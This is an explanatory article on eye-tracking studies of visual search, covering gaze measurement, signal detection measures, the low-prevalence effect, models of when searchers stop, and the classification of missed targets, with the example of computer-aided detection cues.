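# Eye-tracking evidence on how automated cues change where people search and when they stop

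## The basics of visual search, gaze recording and automated cues

Visual search is the task of finding a target among other things, such as a tumour in a mammogram or a vehicle in an aerial photograph. In many workplaces, software now scans the image first and marks possible targets. Suppose an analyst has to report every vehicle in a large aerial image of roads and farmland. A detection program has drawn boxes around two vehicles, one at a crossroads and one beside a barn, but not around a third, which is half hidden under trees near the lower edge. The analyst checks both boxes, looks along a road and closes the image without reporting the third vehicle. She might have missed it without the software too. Researchers study whether such boxes make misses more likely by recording where people look when they search images with and without marks.

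### Why a search is a sequence of fixations

The analyst cannot take in the whole image at a glance because only the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, provides high-resolution vision, and sharpness falls quickly around it. Researchers express distance from the point of gaze in degrees of visual angle; one degree is about one centimetre on a screen 60 cm from the eyes. The 2026 study *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina* tested young adults' vision between 2.5° and 15° from the point of gaze. The smallest symbol they could identify grew about eightfold over that range, while the density of cones, the cells used for detailed vision, fell by only about half, so part of the loss must arise in the brain. According to *Resolution limit of the eye* (2025), resolution falls by a factor of 2.3 for black-and-white patterns and nearly five for red-green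 ones between the fovea and 10°.

People therefore point the fovea at one place after another. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot, typically for 200 to 330 milliseconds, during which they take in detail. A saccade is the fast movement from one fixation to the next. Models of search often give every fixation the same length, about 250 milliseconds, but most search fixations lasted under 200 milliseconds in the tasks of *Hold it there! Dynamic adjustment of fixation duration in visual search tasks* (2026). The number of fixations counted also depends on the minimum duration the analyst chooses, often around 100 milliseconds. Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on a region during one search, so four fixations of 250 milliseconds on the box at the crossroads make a dwell time of one second.

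The useful field of view is the area around each fixation within which the searcher can do the task at hand. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, trace its limits to acuity, crowding and attention. Crowding makes an object harder to recognise when it has close neighbours, so a letter that is legible on its own becomes illegible between two others of the same size. Attention limits the field even when every item is legible. A viewer who fixates the centre of a clock face can read each number in turn, but may need more than one fixation to find a number that is out of sequence. The third vehicle, tucked among trees, probably has a smaller useful field around it than it would on open ground.

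The size of the useful field is hard to quantify. One study reviewed by Wu and Wolfe estimated a radius of 3.5° for faint lung nodules. In another, which showed chest films for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5° from the point of gaze. The field also depends on time. *Individual differences in crowding predict visual search performance* (2021) reports that people more affected by crowding held each fixation longer, and proposes that the useful field is best understood as the area within which a person can tell target from non-target in a certain amount of time.

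If the analyst's image spanned 40° by 25° and the nodule radius of 3.5° also held for vehicles, she would need at least 26 fixations to cover it, or about nine seconds at three fixations a second. Real fixations overlap and leave gaps, so a thorough search would take longer. With a radius of 5°, the minimum drops to 13 fixations. Coverage, the share of an image that fell inside the useful field of at least one fixation, therefore also depends on the radius the researcher assumes. Wu and Wolfe advise caution with any absolute coverage figure but find comparisons more convincing. Unless the useful field changed between two conditions, they think it is reasonable to conclude from gaze data that searchers looked at more of the image in one than in the other.

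### How an eye tracker finds the point of gaze

Asking people where they looked is not much use. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places they thought they had fixated. They did better than chance, but no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. They knew which parts of a scene are worth looking at but had no special knowledge of their own eye movements.

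Most eye trackers are video cameras aimed at the eye. Lamps shine infrared or near-infrared light, which the viewer cannot see, and produce a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). Software locates this reflection and the centre of the pupil in each video frame. The pupil centre moves relative to the reflection when the eye turns, but the two move more or less together when the head shifts slightly. The line from one to the other therefore shows the direction of the eye, largely unaffected by small head movements.

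That line is still in the coordinates of the camera image, and calibration converts it into a position on the screen. The participant looks at a set of markers with known positions, usually between one and 13, and the software fits equations that relate the eye image to those positions. The participant then looks at a second set of markers to check the calibration. The average distance between each marker and the estimated gaze is the tracker's inaccuracy.

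*Eye tracker calibration* (Hooge, Hessels and colleagues, 2024) collected the makers' accuracy figures for 15 trackers of this type, which ranged from 0.3° to 0.75°. Makers test under conditions that suit their product, so a laboratory should expect somewhat worse accuracy. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual limit for trackers that rely on the pupil centre at about 0.5°, or half a centimetre on the analyst's screen. A tracker with that accuracy can easily show whether someone looked at the barn or the trees, but it cannot reliably distinguish between two parked cars that appear a few millimetres apart. Sampling speed is seldom a problem for such questions, because even at 30 samples a second, a fixation of 100 milliseconds yields three samples on the same object.

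Part of the error arises because the pupil's centre can shift when the pupil widens or narrows, so the recorded gaze moves while the eye stays still. Hooge and colleagues had three experienced participants, all co-authors, return their gaze to the same marker 80 times. One participant's pupil ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 millimetres during the task although the lighting stayed constant. Correcting for pupil size shrank the area over which the recorded positions scattered by 22, 44 and 50 percent. With a different device that films the retina, the same researchers found that people can return to a target precisely, which suggests that the error comes more from the pupil method than from the person. It would therefore help to keep screen brightness the same when comparing images with and without an aid.

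Even a perfect eye tracker would record only where the eyes point, and people can attend to a place without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (2020) credits the first systematic work on it to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who kept his eyes on a pinhole in a darkened room and found that he could direct his attention elsewhere. People also look at things and fail to see them. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) open *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* with the examples of car keys on a cluttered desk and a motorcycle at an intersection. A fixation on the third vehicle therefore would not prove that the analyst noticed it. She may also have had a chance to notice it without fixating it, if it fell inside the useful field of a nearby fixation.

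### Hits, false alarms and the two measures behind them

The analyst scores a hit when she reports a target that is present and a miss when she does not report it. Reporting a target when none is present is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real targets she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of target-free cases in which she reports one.

Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate alone measures how well a searcher sees targets. Someone who answers "yes" to every image, for example, has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory treats each answer as a comparison between the evidence the searcher gets from an image and a level she has set, called the criterion. She answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds the criterion. Images with a target give more evidence on average than images without one, but the amounts overlap. Sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is the distance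 between these two averages in standard deviations. The measure c is the position of the criterion relative to the neutral point, where she would favour neither answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory and gives the formulas.

With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the formulas are

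d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose the analyst reports 80 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of empty images. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 0.84 + 1.28, about 2.1, and c is 0.44 / 2, about 0.2. The positive c means that she leans towards "no". A colleague with 90 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms also has a d' of about 2.1, and his c is about −0.2. He sees no better than she does, but he finds more targets because he needs less evidence to say "yes". According to Stanislaw and Todorov, Garland told the Radiological Society of North America in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which seemed mysterious until researchers found that different leanings towards "yes" or "no" were partly responsible.

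A box on an image could raise the hit rate by helping the searcher tell vehicles from sheds or by making her readier to say "vehicle". d' and the criterion separate these two effects only if both sets of evidence follow bell curves with the same spread. Yes-or-no answers alone can't test that assumption, and if it fails, d' shifts with the criterion. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem, because their z is infinite. A common fix replaces a false-alarm rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of target-free images. For a searcher with a hit rate of 80 percent and no false alarms, this gives a d' of about 3.1 with 40 target-free images and 3.9 with 400, even if she behaves identically in both cases. Experiments on aids often use easy displays that produce few false alarms, so small differences in d' between them are somewhat suspect.

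### Cues, silence and prevalence

A cue, or mark, is a sign that an automated aid places on an image to indicate that a target may be there. The boxes around the first two vehicles are cues. The third vehicle is an unmarked target, a real target that the aid failed to mark. An aid that marks nothing on an image is called silent, which amounts to reporting "no target". In medicine, software that marks suspicious places for a human reader is called computer-aided detection, or CAD. In many experiments, the experimenter decides in advance where the marks will go instead of using detection software. This gives exact control over how often the marks are wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of a real aid.

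How much a searcher should infer from an unmarked image depends on prevalence, the share of images that contain a target. If an aid has the same rates as the analyst above, 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms, and half of 1,000 images contain a target, it will leave 550 images unmarked, and 100 of those, or 18 percent, will contain a target. If only 1 percent of the images contain a target, the same aid will leave 893 unmarked, and two of those, or about 0.2 percent, will contain one. Laboratory studies often use a prevalence near 50 percent, whereas in breast screening, as Brunyé and colleagues note, the rate of malignant tumours is at or below 1 percent. A searcher who relaxes when the aid marks nothing would be careless at 50 percent prevalence but seldom wrong at 1 percent, although her task is still to find the rare targets.

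### Two questions and what each kind of record can settle

Two questions about such aids are whether cues move fixations away from the unmarked regions of an image and whether cues, or their absence, make people stop searching sooner.

Response time, the interval between the appearance of the image and the answer, is the easiest thing to record, but it cannot settle the first question. The analyst might take 12 seconds both with and without the boxes, yet spend eight of those seconds on the boxes when they are present. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* (2016) argues that search time reflects both how many items a person processes and how long she spends on each, whether or not a target is present. A quicker answer may therefore mean that she skipped regions, or that she looked everywhere more briefly.

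Giving up early also distorts response times. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (2019) discusses an experiment in which response times rose less steeply with the number of items when people judged whether a target was present than when they had to locate or identify one. According to the paper, this is more likely because people quit searching crowded displays before finding the target than because they searched more efficiently. Only a gaze record shows which parts of the image people did not look at.

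Gaze recordings show where a person looked before ending a search, but not why the search ended. The quitting threshold is the amount of unsuccessful search after which a person reports that no target is present. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (2022) notes that these target-absent responses have been studied far less than target detection. Stopping sooner saves time but increases the risk of missing a target, and the decision also depends on how likely the searcher thinks a target is. Two people with the same fixations can have stopped for different reasons, such as having seen enough or not expecting a target.

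People also use inference when they answer that a target is absent. When they look for an orange item among red and green ones, they report its absence almost as fast with many items as with few, though a display without the target has nothing in it to catch the eye. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025) summarizes the reasoning behind such an answer as "I would have found it". An analyst with an automated aid can also reason that the software would have boxed the target. Eye tracking cannot record that thought, so to detect its influence, an experimenter has to vary what the aid does, or how often targets occur, and then compare misses and false alarms as well as fixations.

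## Rare-target experiments and models of when searchers stop

People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they also answer "absent" faster. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found this in a task that loosely resembled baggage screening. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They reported a tool in only 0.03 percent of the images that had none.

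Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and its size depends on the task. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58 percent of the targets at 50 percent prevalence but only 40 percent at 10 percent prevalence. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists studies that found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, signs of cancer in mammograms, and a horizontal line among vertical ones. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

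Wolfe and his co-authors noticed that misses tended to follow runs of quick answers. They proposed that each correct "absent" answer encourages people to answer slightly faster the next time, until they regularly give up in less time than it takes, on average, to find a target. This could be ordinary haste, since anyone who gives the same answer a hundred times in a row may become careless.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested the haste explanation by putting a target in 98 percent of the images in a simulated baggage search, so that "present" became the habitual answer. If habit alone made people hasty, "present" answers should have become faster. They did not, but false alarms rose. In a second experiment, prevalence moved gradually between 100 percent and zero over hundreds of images. How readily people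 said "target" (their criterion) and how long they took to answer "absent" rose and fell with prevalence. How well they could tell targets from other objects (d') and how long they took to answer "present" did not.

### The chance that a target remains

Stopping earlier when targets are rare is not necessarily a mistake. Let p be the prevalence, and let c be the probability that the search so far would have found a target if there had been one. If the searcher has found nothing, either the image has no target, which has probability 1 − p, or it has one that she missed, which has probability p(1 − c). The two add up to 1 − pc, so the chance that a target remains is

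p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose the analyst has searched an aerial image thoroughly enough to have an 80 percent chance of finding any vehicle in it, and has found none. If half of her images contain a vehicle, the chance that this one does is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. If only 2 percent of her images contain one, the chance is 0.004/0.984, or about 0.4 percent. To be equally sure at 50 percent prevalence, she would have to search until she had a 99.6 percent chance of finding any vehicle. When an aid marks nothing, it lowers p in the same formula before she starts searching.

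The formula also gives the chance that searching longer will find a vehicle. If another few seconds would raise c from 0.8 to 0.9, that chance is 0.05/0.6, about 8 percent, at the higher prevalence and 0.002/0.984, about 0.2 percent, at the lower one. The same extra time is therefore about forty times less likely to turn up a vehicle at the lower prevalence. But if the analyst stops at c = 0.8, she misses one vehicle in five at either prevalence. If she only wants few wrong answers per hour, she should stop early, but a screening programme that promises to find most tumours can't accept the same rule.

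To follow the calculation, a searcher needs a fair idea of c, which means knowing how easy the target would be to find. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues doubt that people use this knowledge. Their participants looked for a line tilted 45° to the right in a grid of 22 by 16 lines, and the researchers varied the tilt of the other lines to make the target harder or easier to find. Some trials lasted only 200 milliseconds and others had no time limit. People who used their knowledge of the difficulty should have searched longest where the brief display had hurt their accuracy most, but the researchers found no relationship between search time and this loss of accuracy. The abstract is short and covers one kind of display, but it suggests that the formula is better as a standard to compare people with than as a description of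 what they do.

### A threshold that moves with experience

The models instead assume that people learn from recent trials how long to search. Most are based on Guided Search, a family of models that Wolfe and others have developed since 1989. In Guided Search, a first stage processes the whole display at once and gives every item a salience value, a measure of how much it stands out or resembles the target. The searcher then attends to the items one by one, in descending order of salience, until one looks like the target.

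To explain how a search ends when no item is the target, Chun and Wolfe (1996) added a cut-off. The searcher ignores every item whose salience falls below it and answers "absent" once she has rejected all the others. *Competitive guided search* (Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues, 2013) explains that with a cut-off that excludes a quarter of the items, she would check about six items out of eight or twelve out of sixteen. The cut-off rises after a correct "absent" answer, so she checks fewer items on the next trial, and falls after a miss, so she checks more. The quitting threshold therefore moves in the opposite direction to the cut-off.

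Rare targets disrupt this mechanism. If one image in 100 contains a target, the analyst can shorten her search after each of the other 99. She can lengthen it after the remaining image only if she misses the target and learns that she did. Her searches get shorter until she misses enough targets to keep the threshold steady.

A threshold of this kind explains the quick "absent" answers and the misses, but not the false alarms at 98 percent prevalence. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed that prevalence changes both the quitting threshold and a decision criterion that the searcher applies to every item she attends to. The quitting threshold explains a missed vehicle if the analyst's eyes never reach the trees, while her criterion may explain it if she looks at the dark shape under the branches and takes it for a shed. When vehicles are rare, she stops sooner and demands more evidence before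 she calls something a vehicle, and both changes produce misses. When almost every image has a vehicle, she searches longer and accepts weaker evidence, so she misses less and raises more false alarms. A model in which prevalence shifts only one overall criterion does not fit their results.

The two changes should also look different in eye-tracking data. If people visit fewer regions before answering "absent", that would suggest a lower quitting threshold. A shift in the criterion is harder to see, but *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes work that uses dwell time on single items to detect such shifts, assuming that people look at an item until they have enough evidence to accept or reject it.

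### A quit unit that competes with the items

Moran and colleagues wanted a stopping rule that reproduced the whole spread of response times as well as the average. They used an existing set of more than 100,000 trials from three tasks: finding a red bar among green ones (each additional item added about 1 millisecond to the search), a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones (about 9 milliseconds), and a 2 among 5s (about 43 milliseconds). Several plausible rules fit such data poorly. Real "present" and "absent" times overlap a great deal, but if people checked every item before answering "absent", those answers would bunch together and come almost entirely after the "present" answers.

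People also can't simply be stopping when an internal timer runs out. Suppose half of a person's "absent" answers come within 2.5 seconds, and on one trial she finds the target after 3 seconds. The timer must have run slowly on that trial. Because the timer runs independently of the search, it was just as likely to run fast, and she would then have missed the target. There should be about one miss for every late hit, but searchers have many late hits and few misses.

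Moran and colleagues' solution is a quit unit, a sort of extra item in the display that ends the search with an "absent" answer if attention selects it. Before each new item is selected, the quit unit competes with all the items that remain. If q is the strength of the quit unit and S is the summed salience of the remaining items, the probability of quitting at that point is

q / (q + S)

The quit unit starts at zero and gains strength with every rejected item, while S shrinks because fewer items remain. Both changes raise the probability of quitting, so it increases faster as the search goes on.

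If a display has eight items, each with a salience of 1, and q grows by 0.05 with each rejection, the probability of quitting is about 0.7 percent after one rejection (0.05/7.05), 5 percent after four (0.2/4.2) and 26 percent after seven (0.35/1.35). This searcher checks 6.9 of the eight items on average when there is no target, and misses 14 percent of targets that are no more salient than the other items. If q grows by 0.2 instead, the searcher checks only 5.3 items and misses 33 percent. A faster-growing quit unit thus has the same effects as rare targets. These numbers are only illustrative, and the searcher would miss fewer salient targets because attention would tend to select them earlier.

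With this rule the model fitted the response times and error rates in all three tasks, although psychologists had long thought that different mechanisms governed them. This is good evidence that the rule describes how the chance of stopping grows within a trial, but weaker evidence about prevalence, because the data came from ordinary laboratory searches that did not compare rare targets with frequent ones. The formula also implies that a conspicuous non-target, which adds to S, should delay quitting until the searcher has attended to it, whereas some experiments find that a salient distractor makes people stop sooner.

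### The quitting signal in Guided Search 6

Wolfe (2021) simulated the adaptive threshold and the item criterion together in Guided Search 6. The simulated searcher selects a new item every 50 milliseconds and can process five at a time. Evidence about each item drifts, with random noise, from a starting point towards a "target" bound or a "distractor" bound. Without the noise, reaching a bound would take 200 milliseconds. Once the searcher has identified the first item, a separate noisy signal starts to climb towards the quitting threshold. The trial ends with "present" if an item reaches the target bound, and with "absent" if the quitting signal reaches its threshold first. The quitting threshold is proportional to the number of items.

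Each answer then adjusts the settings for the next trial:

| Outcome | What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Starting point moves towards "target" | One step |
| False alarm | Starting point moves towards "distractor" | 16 steps |
| Correct "absent" | Quitting threshold falls | One step |
| Miss | Quitting threshold rises | 1 / (error goal × prevalence × 2) steps |

Wolfe set the error goal, the share of targets the searcher is prepared to miss, to 8 percent and simulated 10,000 trials at each of five prevalence levels from 10 to 90 percent. As prevalence rose, "absent" answers took longer, "present" times changed little, the criterion shifted from cautious to liberal, and d' stayed nearly constant, as in the experiments. When he switched off the adjustment of either the starting point or the quitting threshold, the model no longer reproduced this pattern. This supports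 the two-part account, though Wolfe does not claim that only this model could produce these results.

The step sizes also determine the miss rate at which the model should settle. The threshold is stable when its rises and falls cancel out over many trials. If false alarms are negligible, a proportion 1 − p of trials lower it by one step, where p is the target prevalence, and a proportion pm raise it, where m is the miss rate. Balancing the two gives m = 2e(1 − p), where e is the error goal. With a goal of 8 percent, the model misses 8 percent of targets at 50 percent prevalence and about 14 percent at 10 percent prevalence, and it cannot settle above 16 percent at any prevalence. In the 2005 experiment, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, which is more than the doubling these steps allow. Wolfe did not simulate prevalences below 10 percent and presents the exact values as adjustable, so the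 mismatch does not refute the model, but it suggests that something besides the simulated threshold contributes to misses of very rare targets.

Without the prevalence term, the model would have the opposite problem. By the same calculation, its miss rate would be 72 percent at 10 percent prevalence, and at 2 percent prevalence its threshold would never stop falling. The model avoids this by making each miss count for more when targets are rare, up to 62.5 steps at 10 percent prevalence. A person could do the same only with some sense of how rare the targets are.

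The simulation does not model eye movements or item positions, so it can predict how much search precedes an "absent" answer but not which parts of an image remain unsearched.

### Forced delays and bursts of frequent targets

If people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, slowing them down should help, but it did not in a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and others. The experiment used images that resembled luggage X-rays and gave people "speeding tickets" when they answered too fast. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that "absent" answers became slower, but accuracy, sensitivity and criterion stayed the same.

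Peltier and Becker suspect that people had already decided the target was absent, stopped searching and waited before pressing the key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, add other explanations. Monitoring the time may have become a second task that competed with the search. People may also have learned to start searching later, which avoided the penalty but added no search time. Or the slowdown may have been too small to overcome the habit of answering "absent". In each of these cases the delay lengthened the trial without adding useful search. A delay also gives people no reason to accept weaker evidence, so it would not change their criterion. A gaze record could distinguish some of these explanations by showing whether the eyes moved to new regions during the extra time.

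The speeding tickets were part of a series of seven experiments in which Wolfe and his co-authors also tried having two people search together, adding some frequent targets to the rare ones, and showing several targets in an image. The hit rate for rare targets rose only when they interrupted the rare-target blocks, which had no feedback, with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback after every answer.

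Those bursts also raised false alarms and left sensitivity unchanged, so people had become more willing to say "target" but no better at telling whether one was there. Among 10,000 images with a prevalence of 1 percent, raising the hit rate by ten percentage points finds ten more targets, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point produces 99 more false alarms. Whether the extra hits justify the extra false alarms depends on how harmful a miss is.

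### Quitting without feedback

The adaptive models require people to know when they have missed something. Laboratory participants often get this feedback, but an analyst or radiologist seldom does, at least before the next image. For a one-off search, such as looking for leftovers in the refrigerator, Wolfe assumes that people set the threshold from long experience of how long such a search should take.

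In 2022, Becker and two co-authors tested another source of information, people's own detection times. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* starts from the idea that people without feedback still know how long their successful searches took. To vary that time while keeping the displays the same, the experimenters tracked participants' eyes and made a target appear near the point of gaze at a chosen moment. When targets appeared later, detection times rose by about 2 seconds, but people took only 0.65 seconds longer to answer "absent", about a third of the increase. Making detection times more variable had no effect.

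This supports the idea that experience can shift a searcher's quitting threshold even without feedback about misses. Unfortunately, it also implies that a searcher who quits early will find mainly the easy targets, which turn up quickly. If she judges by her successes, she will conclude that searches are short, and she will have no experience that shows otherwise.

Feedback may also influence the criterion. In some classification tasks without feedback, people become more willing to call ambiguous items targets as targets become rarer, a shift called prevalence-induced concept change. The opposite happens in rare-target searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines the question through a meta-analysis of criterion shifts. The 2025 paper on intrinsic motivation reports that false feedback can reduce the low-prevalence effect. If searchers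 use an adaptive threshold, any feedback that makes them think they are missing more targets than they are should do the same.

Expectations can come from instructions as well as experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) concerns searches for explosive hazards under time pressure, where people's expectations may not match how common the hazards are. Its account, which is close to Guided Search 6, is that low prevalence moves the starting point of evidence accumulation towards "distractor" and that people also stop too early.

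Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found that making targets rare reduces accuracy less as people get older, and they discuss the result in terms of the quitting threshold. Older people would show this pattern if they searched longer before answering "absent", so an average threshold for a group of mixed ages may describe few of its members.

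A moving quitting threshold may not be the main thing that determines search time. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* raised this doubt in 2016 because search time also depends on how long people spend on each item, so two people who take equally long to answer "absent" may have different thresholds.

### Motor slips, lapses of attention and failures of recognition

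Fleck and Mitroff proposed in 2007 that in many low-prevalence misses, people find the target but have already pressed the "absent" key because they have pressed it so often before. To test this, they had 20 young adults look for a tool among 3, 6, 12 or 18 non-overlapping photographs of objects. Half could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next trial. Each person saw 200 displays at 50 percent prevalence, 200 at 10 percent and 1,000 at 2 percent.

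| Miss rate by prevalence | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction possible, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction possible, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

People who had a key to correct their responses caught well over half of their misses at the lowest prevalence, and 94 percent of all corrections were for misses. People without the key also seemed to notice some of their errors. They slowed down by 161 milliseconds on average after missing a rare target, even though they weren't told about the miss.

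The result shows that some misses in fast laboratory searches are motor errors, so experiments on rare targets should let people correct their answers. The claim that correctable searches show no prevalence effect is weaker. After corrections, the miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 percent, and with ten people in the group, that difference may be real even though it was not statistically significant.

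Slips don't explain all the other results either. In the harder 2007 searches, the low-prevalence effect persisted despite attempts to remove hasty answers. In Wolfe and Van Wert's search with 98 percent prevalence, people did not speed up their "present" answers, though they gave them almost every time. Fleck and Mitroff themselves think slips are an unlikely cause of misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and sees fewer than 100 a day. Their participants took under three seconds per display, which is closer to airport screening, at about three to five seconds per bag.

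People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after measuring how often the thoughts of 60 people drifted from the task while they searched for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence. If they are right, a miss rate at low prevalence combines trials on which people searched attentively with trials on which they hardly searched at all. A threshold fitted to both kinds of trial together might describe neither, and the stopping rule would be the wrong thing to improve.

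In other cases the searcher looks at a rare target and fails to recognise it. *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that this happens often. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) examined the question in four experiments, one with eye tracking. Some used rapid serial presentation, in which items appear one after another at a pace the experimenter sets. Participants cannot end such a search early, so early stopping cannot explain any misses that persist. The paper attributes the low-prevalence effect to perception.

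Peltier and Becker, however, had found earlier that people never inspected most of the rare targets they missed. The displays may partly explain the disagreement, because people look at almost everything in a small array but can quit searching a large, cluttered image without looking at whole regions of it. In the two-part account, a missed target that the searcher never looked at points to the quitting threshold, while one that the searcher inspected and rejected points to the item criterion.

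## Sorting missed targets by where and how long the eyes rested

The design of an aid also depends on whether the analyst's eyes ever reached the third vehicle. A box could draw her eyes to the trees, but if she had already looked at the vehicle and rejected it, she would still have to change her mind.

The usual method of telling such misses apart comes from radiology. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) recorded the eye movements of clinicians who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. They wanted to know whether readers failed to look at the nodules they missed or looked at them without identifying them. As Brunyé and colleagues describe the method, it works roughly like this:

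1. Draw a circle with a radius of 2.8° around the missed nodule.
2. If no fixation falls inside the circle, count the miss as a search error.
3. If the eyes rested inside the circle for less than 600 milliseconds, count it as a recognition error.
4. If they rested there for longer, count it as a decision error.

The time limit is based on the idea that a reader who only glances at a nodule has not separated it from the background, while one who looks longer has noticed that the spot deserves attention but judged it normal. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody classed about 30 percent of the misses as search errors, 25 percent as recognition errors and 45 percent as decision errors, so the readers' eyes had come close to about 70 percent of the nodules they missed.

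Suppose the analyst misses three vehicles in one image. Her only fixation near the first, under some trees, lasts 250 milliseconds and lands 3.2° away. Her only fixation near the second, beside a hedge, also lasts 250 milliseconds but lands 2.4° away. She fixates three times within 1° of the third, in a farmyard, for a total of 800 milliseconds. Under the 1978 rule, the first miss is a search error, the second a recognition error and the third a decision error.

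### How the result depends on the circle and the time limit

Each of these labels changes under circle sizes or time limits that other studies would support. In a follow-up study that Brunyé and colleagues describe, readers recognised nodules more accurately when they fixated within 2° of them. The 3.5° estimate of the useful field for faint nodules would justify a larger circle, and some researchers use a time limit of 1,000 milliseconds.

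| Missed vehicle | 2.8°, 600 ms | 2°, 600 ms | 3.5°, 600 ms | 2.8°, 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the trees | Search | Search | Recognition | Search |
| Beside the hedge | Recognition | Search | Recognition | Recognition |
| In the farmyard | Decision | Decision | Decision | Recognition |

Measurement error can have the same effect. A tracker that is off by 0.5° could record the fixation near the hedge as 2.9° from the vehicle, just outside the original circle.

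The size of the circle also affects how often the eyes land in it by accident. Suppose the analyst's gaze moved at random over her 40° by 25° image. A circle with a radius of 2.8° covers about 2.5 percent of the image, so the chance that 30 fixations, or about ten seconds of search, all fall outside it is 0.975 to the power of 30, or 47 percent. The chance is 68 percent for a radius of 2° and 31 percent for 3.5°. With 60 fixations and the 2.8° circle, it drops to 22 percent. People don't search at random, but the calculation shows that a longer search will produce fewer search errors even if the searcher is no better at choosing where to look. It also shows that some misses may be classed as recognition errors only because the eyes landed in the circle on the way to somewhere else.

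Researchers also have to choose whether the time limit applies to single fixations or to total dwell time. Few single fixations would last longer than 600 milliseconds. If the analyst's three fixations in the farmyard count separately, her miss there counts as a recognition error.

A single time limit is questionable even when researchers agree on how to apply it. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in searches for several targets, points out that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, so the rule may put a miss in the wrong category. A broken rib with a clear gap may need only a glance, while a faint shadow behind the heart might take the reader two seconds to detect.

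### What a long dwell can mean

*Detection or decision errors?* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan, 2004) gives some support to the idea that readers notice something at the nodules they go on to miss. Seven experienced radiologists looked for 81 nodules in 120 chest X-rays, 65 of which were normal, and missed 27 percent of the nodules. The missed nodules were about as conspicuous as the detected ones on a measure combining size, edge sharpness and contrast with the surroundings.

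Four of the radiologists also had their eyes tracked on 45 of the images. They fixated every nodule they missed, so none of their misses were search errors. They looked at the missed nodules for 3.1 seconds on average, about half as long as they looked at the nodules they reported. In 65 percent of the misses, the dwell exceeded one second, which Manning and colleagues took as the limit for detection without recognition. When the radiologists correctly judged a region to be normal, 80 percent of the decisions took less than a second. They therefore looked at most of the missed nodules for longer than they usually looked at normal tissue.

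This does not prove that they recognised the nodules. Brunyé and colleagues note that long fixations can also reflect uncertainty that ends in a wrong identification. In a later study by Manning and others, radiologists spent more time on spots they wrongly reported as nodules than on real nodules they reported correctly. A long dwell seems to show that a spot was hard to judge, but not necessarily that the reader identified it and then misjudged its importance. To separate the two, Brunyé and colleagues suggest asking readers to think aloud or to label each feature they notice. Pupil size may also help, because the pupil widens within a second of fixation when a feature is hard to recognise.

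A short dwell can also have more than one cause. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of thin cross-sections. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the final scan. Twenty radiologists failed to notice it, although their eyes rested on it for 329 milliseconds on average. By the 1978 rule, most of these misses would be recognition errors. The gorilla was easy to see in control conditions, so the radiologists probably missed it because they were looking for small, round, white spots. A radiologist who missed a faint nodule after the same dwell might have done so because there was too little to see.

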